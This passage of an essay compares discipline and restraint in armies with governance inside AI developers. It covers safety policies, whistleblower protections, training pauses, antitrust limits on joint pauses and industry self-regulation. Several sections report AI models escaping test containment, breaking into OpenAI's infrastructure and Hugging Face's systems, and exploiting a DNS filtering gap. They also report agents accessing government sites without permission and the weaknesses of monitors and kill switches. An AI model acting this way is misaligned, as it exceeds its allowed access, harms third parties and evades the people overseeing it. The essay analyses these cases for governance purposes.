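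Bell made a similar argument about soldiers' treatment of civilians in *Military Culture and Restraint toward Civilians in War* (2016), using the Ugandan civil wars. Between 1981 and 1986, Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Army fought the government from the Luwero Triangle, a rural area north of the capital. It taught its fighters politics, had a written code against stealing from villagers or harming them, and executed some of its own men for killing civilians. The government's army killed civilians there on a vast scale.

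Museveni's army won and became the national army. In 1989, while it was fighting rebels in the east, its soldiers locked men in a railway wagon at Mukura, and 69 suffocated. The army had grown fast and absorbed many former opponents, which could have weakened its culture of restraint. But its situation had also changed. As a rebel force it had depended on the villagers of Luwero for food, recruits and information, while in the east it was fighting among people it suspected of helping its enemies. A culture of restraint may survive a change of members less well than Bell's argument implies, or the army's earlier restraint may have owed more to its dependence on villagers than to the lessons.

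### Groups without a firm chain of command

All of this assumes an organisation that can train, command and punish its members. Most armed groups today are loose alliances in which each commander runs his own unit. The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein surveyed more than a thousand former fighters in Sierra Leone and found that abuse of civilians was worst in units that could not police their members. These units lacked ways to punish indiscipline, had recruited with material rewards and were more ethnically mixed. Discipline therefore matters in irregular forces too, though many have little of it.

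Restraint in such groups often comes from outside the group. Terry and McQuinn's study compares two jihadist groups that had much the same doctrine and took over towns in northern Mali in 2012. Ansar Dine, in Kidal, had recruited among local Tuareg families and relied on the established Islamic judges, who endorsed a decision not to use corporal punishment there. MUJAO, in Gao, had looser ties to its town, replaced the judges with its own, and cut off the hands of thieves. But Ansar Dine was less restrained away from Kidal, and its conduct changed sharply after French forces arrested alleged sympathisers and searched camps. Restraint that depends on local people's influence can disappear when the local situation changes.

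Young men among South Sudan's armed cattle-keepers grow up together in cattle camps, choose their own leaders and go home between fights. They have no barracks or courts martial. Dinka and Nuer codes once deterred them from killing people the codes protected through fear of spiritual pollution, which worked even without witnesses or commanders. In the 1990s a political leader argued that fighting government forces did not carry the same spiritual danger, and fighters in the recent war have applied that argument to anyone allied with the government. An internalised rule can work without a chain of command, but whoever has the authority to interpret it can also suspend it.

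### When commanders want the abuse

Strong discipline makes an army do what its leaders want, which may be the opposite of restraint. In Colombia, the FARC-EP controlled its fighters more tightly than the smaller ELN, another left-wing rebel group. Both groups punished rape with death, and their fighters committed it rarely compared with the paramilitaries. The FARC-EP was sometimes two to four times the ELN's size, but it committed seven times as many massacres and planted ten times as many landmines. Its fighters seldom acted on their own, so its leaders directed most of this violence.

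The German army on the eastern front is a still starker case, because it could have punished crimes against civilians and chose not to. German courts martial sentenced thousands of soldiers to death, mostly for desertion and similar offences. But in May 1941, weeks before the invasion of the Soviet Union, the high command decreed that the army need not prosecute soldiers for crimes against civilians there. The historian Omer Bartov has argued that letting soldiers abuse the population compensated them for their harsh discipline.

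Terry and McQuinn separate violence as policy, which leaders order, from violence as practice, which they merely tolerate. Better training or more sergeants can reduce violence as practice. Internal discipline helps against violence as policy only if soldiers are willing to disobey, and armies spend most of their effort teaching them to obey. Here the values that Terry and McQuinn recommend have an advantage over the orders that Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard preferred, because a soldier who has only learned to follow orders has no basis for refusing a criminal one.

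On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police had orders to shoot Arab villagers who broke a curfew, including those still at work who had not heard about it. At Kafr Qasim, one platoon commander carried out the order, and his men killed nearly fifty people coming home from the fields. In most nearby villages, other platoon commanders in the same battalion found ways to let latecomers through, so the case comes close to an experiment. An Israeli military court convicted eight of the men involved and held that soldiers must refuse an order whose illegality is obvious, as if a black flag flew over it. All eight were free by 1960.

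## Discipline inside AI developers

The executives who decide when an AI company trains and releases its models are usually the ones who approved its safety framework. If they decide to ignore it, only a few people inside the company are in a position to stop them, such as directors, an officer with the right to refuse, or staff who object. Most frameworks give these people some role. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the features the policies share.

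### Officers, boards and trusts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns the daily work of carrying it out to a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy and monitors whether safety work gets enough resources. The officer also receives reports of noncompliance, interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. The role combines duties comparable to those of an army's legal adviser, the head of its military police and the drafter of its rules.

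Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This procedure already applied when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, so it did not prevent that change.

In May 2025 Anthropic both followed its policy and loosened it. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Eight days earlier it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its filters, and that few employees were able to steal a model. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

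In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power, dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive over concerns about his candour. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the directors resigned. The NZ Herald reports that he returned within days and that the board got new members. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but they could not run the company without its staff.

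### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. A director can receive complaints about the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect those who report, and to update the board every quarter. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board but only "may" tell the public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell, when no cases are public, whether nobody has broken the policy, nobody has reported a breach, or the board has dealt with one quietly.

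Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published a letter about the dangers of AI that contained few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests this was partly because agreements they had signed with the company forbade them to say more. Departing employees who refused to sign such agreements risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said he expected it to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI promised to drop the harsher terms after the news site Vox reported on them.

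About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not judge whether the resulting decisions were safe, so a company could pass every such review with a reckless decision that it had documented well. This kind of check finds small, definite lapses. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late.

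Some of these protections have been law in California since January 2026, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a person in the company with authority over the matter about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

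The act also lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own published framework. An employee who saw OpenAI break a promise found only in its Preparedness Framework would probably have a weaker legal case, because OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The act's effect also depends on how officials apply it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

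### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced so that the tests would show the models' full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company nobody had told them to target.

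In late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff saw models leaving their test environment and let the evaluation continue, according to the company's technical report as summarised in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

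Some employees had objected even earlier. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two of them emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, no new safeguards followed.

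*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reports a spokesman's reply that OpenAI took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. But the two employees had already reached people with the power to act, so another channel would not have helped them. The 2004 Red Cross study of soldiers found that violations often happen when superiors hint that they will not mind, and a reply about release dates gives a similar hint.

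The employees had also identified a real gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concedes that the company had focused its monitoring on models used internally and on the main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The employees may have had no written rule to cite, because the framework dealt mostly with finished models.

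There had been a similar complaint before. The Sun Journal reported in 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date, and that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, though in the later case the newspaper also saw the emails.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

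After the attack, OpenAI twice paused work on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks | On 20 September a research model escaped its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot |
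| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Training, evaluation and tool use for the newest models, until 1 October |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on |
| Rules that followed | Monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools for the stronger models; a pause if staff cannot quickly rule out a real danger | No live internet access in frontier training; a central way to halt a job's output within 35 seconds |

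Under the August rules, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the activity looks like a serious breach, staff are expected to stop the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. Another weakness, according to Fortune (2026), is that the monitors partly rely on a model's written reasoning, and research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that this does not always reflect what the model is doing.

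The September escape tested the new system within weeks. While searching for information, the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numbers computers can use. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from a Beijing business newspaper, reports that an alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, well inside the limit. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. OpenAI decided not to restart that training run.

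OpenAI attributed the September pause to the 20 September escape in its incident report. News reports also linked the pause to other conduct, including a KQED headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, that connected it to agents accessing government websites without permission. OpenAI disclosed that access around the same time.

OpenAI then rebuilt its training environment to work offline and set its strongest models to attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out the rules on offline training and halting. OpenAI now prepares safety cases before major training runs, but these are still a work in progress.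 Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### How much the pauses prove

OpenAI paused in August without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic did not match the pause, saying that its own safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that would call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's decision counts against the view that no developer can hold back alone.

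But one pause lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, too short to test Anthropic's argument that a developer that stops alone loses its place to careless rivals. Customers could still use OpenAI's products throughout. OpenAI was also protecting itself, since its models had broken into its own infrastructure. A pause over a danger that threatened only outsiders would be stronger evidence of restraint.

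Both pauses followed an escape, whereas a pause commitment is supposed to take effect before anything goes wrong. The August case is a partial exception. The evidence about Astra concerned a capability, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over its hacking ability.

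The monitoring that followed may be the more demanding sacrifice, because it continues beyond two weeks and OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Anthropic has also held back on its own. After reviewing its own tests in the summer, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reports. In November it announced a six-week release pause, which Amodei said could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

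The companies' leaders had authority over all these decisions and could also decide when to resume. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it did not need any outsider's approval to do so.

### Staff as a source of restraint

Employees who disagree with a company can object or leave, but leaving weakens the opposition inside it. In Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo estimated that the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to 16 within a few months. He described people "individually giving up", not an organised protest. By his estimate, the company lost nearly half of the people most likely to object to its next decision, which made those who stayed easier to overrule.

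Resignations carry more weight when the public is paying attention. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and the accompanying warning drew lawmakers' attention. That month, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman, at a staff meeting, had raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals. By then more than a thousand employees across the industry had taken the much safer step of objecting as a group, by signing the July letter calling for the means to slow down together.

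Objections from inside the company have sometimes worked. On 28 September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It is hard to say how much the researchers' arguments mattered by themselves, because the executives, who had dismissed two worried employees earlier in the year, were also facing a public scandal, a paused training programme and a White House meeting the next day.

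A few days later OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was examining the attack with OpenAI's permission. Wang said she was told it was for accessing an executive's email, which she had once needed for work. OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

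Outsiders cannot settle who is right, but colleagues who believe the three will hesitate to speak to an evaluator. California's act would not clearly help them, because it protects reports to officials and to people with authority inside the company, not to outside evaluators. A ban on non-disparagement clauses would not help much either, since a company could still dismiss people under its confidentiality rules.

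Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR among four organisations working inside the company. The protocol provides for discussions with employees and a process for resolving disputes, which could give staff a permitted way to share their concerns with outsiders.

### Mission and loyalty

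Terry and McQuinn found that soldiers hold to a rule more firmly when they and their comrades see it as part of who they are. AI developers have an advantage because many of their researchers joined to make AI safe. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and the company recruits people who share that concern. A researcher who skips a dangerous-capability test in such a company risks the contempt of colleagues.

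The same identity can work against the rule. If employees believe that the world is safer when their company leads, a delay that lets a rival pull ahead looks like a betrayal of the mission. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pause commitment, and staff who accept the argument can support breaking or changing a promise without feeling that they have done wrong.

Many of the OpenAI employees who signed the letter in 2023 probably did so because they trusted Altman and distrusted directors who had explained little. They also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. The letter was the largest collective action by staff at an AI developer up to then, and it defeated the board that was supposed to oversee the chief executive. In Australia's special forces, strong bonds between comrades helped to hide murders. Nothing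 comparable happened at OpenAI, but the staff's loyalty to their leader also prevailed over a formal check on him.

### What one person, or one model, can do

Nobody can secretly train a frontier model alone, because a large training run takes thousands of chips and many people, as does a major release. A developer's biggest decisions are therefore more like the use of gas than the shooting of prisoners. If a developer breaks a rule about these decisions, the breach almost certainly reflects a choice by its leaders, which better discipline among junior staff would not prevent.

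A single engineer can commit smaller violations, such as copying model weights, switching off a monitor, or letting a test continue after a warning. A developer can monitor its staff far better than an army can monitor a patrol, because nearly all the work happens on the developer's own computers. Anthropic plans to log all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious conduct by people as well as models. It also recommends that the industry restrict even chief executives' ability to bypass the rules on internal use of the most capable systems.

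The models themselves now commit many of the violations. After checking more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had left the test environment, in some cases because outside testers had set up the network wrongly. Two affected companies learned they were affected only when Anthropic told them. The rate was about one incident in 47,000 runs, far below the one-in-a-thousand monthly rate imagined earlier for soldiers. But a developer can run a million tests, which at this rate would produce about 21 incidents.

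Punishment does not reliably prevent misconduct by AI models, as armies also find with soldiers. The reward system in OpenAI's September training run penalised escapes, but the model escaped anyway. OpenAI plans to add more alignment training in the new run and has removed the internet connection.

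## Where the comparison with war breaks down

Armies and AI developers both have to decide whether to hold back while a rival may not. Findings about what restrains armies apply to developers only if their situations are alike, and the argument from war to AI rests on four premises:

1. No authority above the parties enforces the rules.
2. The same few parties face each other again and again.
3. A party that breaks a rule injures its rival, which gives the rival a reason to respond.
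4. Rivals may lawfully agree to hold back.

None of the four holds fully for AI developers, though some findings about war survive without them.

### A government above the companies

In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw its best models. Early that month President Trump had signed an executive order on a voluntary system for developers to let the government examine advanced models up to 30 days before release. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

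On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered even foreigners working for American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality for so many users, so it cut off everyone's access the next day. On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to approved organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions.

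The department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, this was the first time anyone had enforced them to control access to an AI model. OpenAI was not under such an order, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that pressure from the administration led it to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to government-vetted organisations.

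Commentators with different politics called this licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order's system was involuntary from the start. The Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

So the government has authority over American developers, but it was not enforcing their promises. The Commerce Department acted on its own security fears, and a few months earlier the same administration had punished Anthropic for keeping two of its limits. The government resembles a patron who supplies ammunition to several armies and can cut off any of them for reasons that may have nothing to do with how they treat prisoners.

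Laws in California and the European Union come closer to enforcing the promises themselves. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and to document this for its AI Office, but not to publish a framework. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's heaviest duties. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

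These laws work better against breaches than against revisions. California's act lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers' promises to pause have mostly failed because the developers revised them, which the act allows. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework also has a reason to promise less in the next one.

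Courts may enforce some promises without a new law. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the 2025 Paris summit, that judges deciding whether a company was negligent look at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, a developer that skipped the tests could lose a lawsuit even if it had never promised to run them. The customary law of war similarly binds states that signed no treaty.

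The lessons from war about rules without an enforcer still apply where no law binds AI developers. No authority governs both American and Chinese developers, and no law specifies when any of them must pause. The record of war crimes trials also suggests caution about relying on governments to enforce rules. States rarely prosecute conduct they wanted, and a government that wants faster AI or fewer limits on military use has a similar reason not to enforce rules against them.

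### New rivals and a decisive lead

Reciprocity works best between a few parties who expect to keep meeting, but the number of AI developers may grow. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, said the cost of building a competitive model appears to be falling. Ferguson called this a good sign for competition, but more developers would make shared restraint harder to maintain. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping a rule for a year, the chance that all of them keep it is 77% with five developers and 60% with ten.

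Two important developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed neither the White House commitments nor those made in Seoul, though both joined a Chinese industry pledge on AI safety in December 2024. They publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and remove its safeguards. The American framework may not cover such models, since Fortune (2026) cites reports that it applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish.

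A developer also cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies. An army that has used gas can stop, and the two sides can return to mutual restraint, as tit for tat requires.

New entrants matter less for short pauses than for long ones. A developer six months behind the leaders will not normally overtake them during a two-month pause. An agreement among the leaders alone could therefore hold for a while, but how long would depend on how far behind the other developers were.

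The belief that one lead could settle the contest is a greater threat. In the summer of 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, discussed AI that could design and build its own successor without human help. A developer that expects the first company with such a system to stay ahead for good has no future round to worry about. That belief is enough to undermine restraint, even if it is false. In the repeated game between two armies, with monthly rounds and instant detection, when the gain from a one-sided violation rises from 5 to 100, restraint is worthwhile only if the contest will last more than four years on average.

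Generals have also often believed that one blow would win a war, and some restraint survived that belief. If Legro is right about why Germany never used its nerve gases, habits inside an organisation can outlast the fear of retaliation. A developer's own culture would then matter more if the AI race can be won outright, because the winner would have less reason to fear retaliation. Morrow found that the risk of a first violation was highest at the start of a war. If developers put off their rules until the last stage of the race, those rules would have to take effect when the temptation to break them was greatest.

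### Who a careless release hurts

A German gas attack killed British soldiers, which gave Britain a reason to retaliate. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in 2026, they harmed Hugging Face, which does not compete with OpenAI to build frontier models. Anthropic and Google do compete with OpenAI, but they had not been attacked and so had nothing to retaliate for. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing (Fortune, 2026).

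The victims of a careless release are more like civilians than enemy soldiers. Reciprocity seems to protect civilians poorly, but Appel and Prorok's results on allies and trading partners were more encouraging. For AI, this suggests that pressure for restraint may come less from rival developers than from customers, insurers and governments, who have something to withhold from a developer.

Injured people can also go to court, which few civilians in a war can do. Suppose a careless release earns a developer 10 and does expected harm of 100 to other people. If courts make the developer pay for more than a tenth of the harm, the release loses money.

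Liability deters a company less when the harm is rare and far larger than the company's assets, as with the disasters that safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs 10,000, so its expected harm is 100. A company that owns only 500 can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is 5. The release is still profitable if it earns more than 5.

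Reciprocity may still work where developers can harm each other directly. If one company's agents broke into another's systems, for example, the victim would know about it and have both the motive and the means to respond. A mutual rule against such intrusions would resemble the ban on gas far more than a rule about safe release does.

### Rivals that may not agree to stop

The Geneva Conventions encourage warring parties to make special agreements with each other, whereas American law discourages competitors from doing so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, including agreements to limit output.

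A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this point to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers bind themselves to the scheme.

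| Version of the scheme | How it works | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work |
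| Formal agreement | The developers promise each other to pause | High, because a court might condemn it per se |

Firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more credible, but Felstead points out that they also help to prove an illegal agreement. Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might be more lenient about frontier AI, since the people at risk are mostly not customers, but a company that lost would owe three times the damages.

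Companies already face this risk. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of all paying users. They argue that the chief executives' public replies to Amodei formed an agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Public approval of an essay looks like weak evidence of a binding deal, but the companies still have to pay lawyers to defend the case.

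In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training or release of models. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any joint delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by helping a less careful developer.

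The test of purpose would be hard to pass, because a pause that reduces danger may also protect the leaders' position. The bill also keeps the notices secret, so customers, investors and voters could not hold companies to an agreement whose terms they had never seen. The exemption would therefore make reciprocity easier, but companies would have less reason to comply for the sake of their reputation.

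Officials responded coldly to the companies' own requests. Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the regulation could also keep new competitors out (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

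Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. For instance, the Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Antitrust law limits some kinds of cooperation between AI developers more than others, and sharing test results is much safer legally than agreeing to stop development. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But Just Security, a law and policy website, reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not cooperating more on security.

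But antitrust law alone does not explain why developers have not paused. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on developers to pause large training runs for six months. Each could lawfully have done so on its own, but none did. Felstead thinks none could be confident that the others would follow.

The soldiers who kept the trench truces of the First World War mostly did so without negotiating. Developers can likewise announce a limit, let outside evaluators confirm it, and wait to see who copies them, as OpenAI copied Anthropic on embedded evaluators. This carries less legal risk than a contract, although the September lawsuit shows that even public replies can be cited in a complaint. If Congress ordered all developers to stop at a given threshold, complying would not be a conspiracy.

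### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Other industries resemble AI more closely than armies do, because their companies also operate under governments and mostly endanger people outside the industry. Two of these industries tried to regulate themselves after a disaster, with very different results.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book on INPO, takes its title from the utilities' belief that a serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them. INPO sent teams that included staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. It then showed the grades to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run company faced the others' disapproval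 in person. The industry's own insurer required INPO membership, and INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Emergency shutdowns across the industry fell sharply in the 1980s, but the commission was tightening its own rules at the same time, so the decline can't all be credited to INPO.

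In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 by making its members adopt safety and environmental codes called Responsible Care. Members reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel those that did badly. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used public records of toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities to compare members with other chemical companies, and found that members improved more slowly.

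Screening seems to have worked backwards here, because companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join. The programme gave dirty companies the same badge as clean ones, so dirty companies gained more from it. That could also explain the slower improvement, if the heaviest polluters found it hardest to change. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for differences between members and non-members, and estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. The association introduced outside certification only in the 2000s.

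| | Nuclear operators under INPO | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO staff and other operators | Members report on themselves | Evaluators and auditors that the developers invite or hire |
| What happens to a bad performer | Shame before other chief executives, trouble with the insurer, pressure on its board | Almost nothing | Bad publicity, and fines for some breaches |
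| What the regulator can do | Shut the plant | Enforce pollution law, but not the programme | Remove a model from the market, without a published standard |
| Competition between members | Little | Strong | Very strong |

AI developers already have better checks than Responsible Care had, but they lack penalties like INPO's. Insurance would be hard to copy because insurers need some record of past losses to set prices, and none exists for AI catastrophes.

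The last row of the table describes the biggest obstacle to an INPO for AI. In the 1980s most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they could show each other their mistakes without helping a competitor. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs had to buy expensive replacement power, but it kept its customers. A developer that withdraws a model may lose customers to developers whose models are still available.
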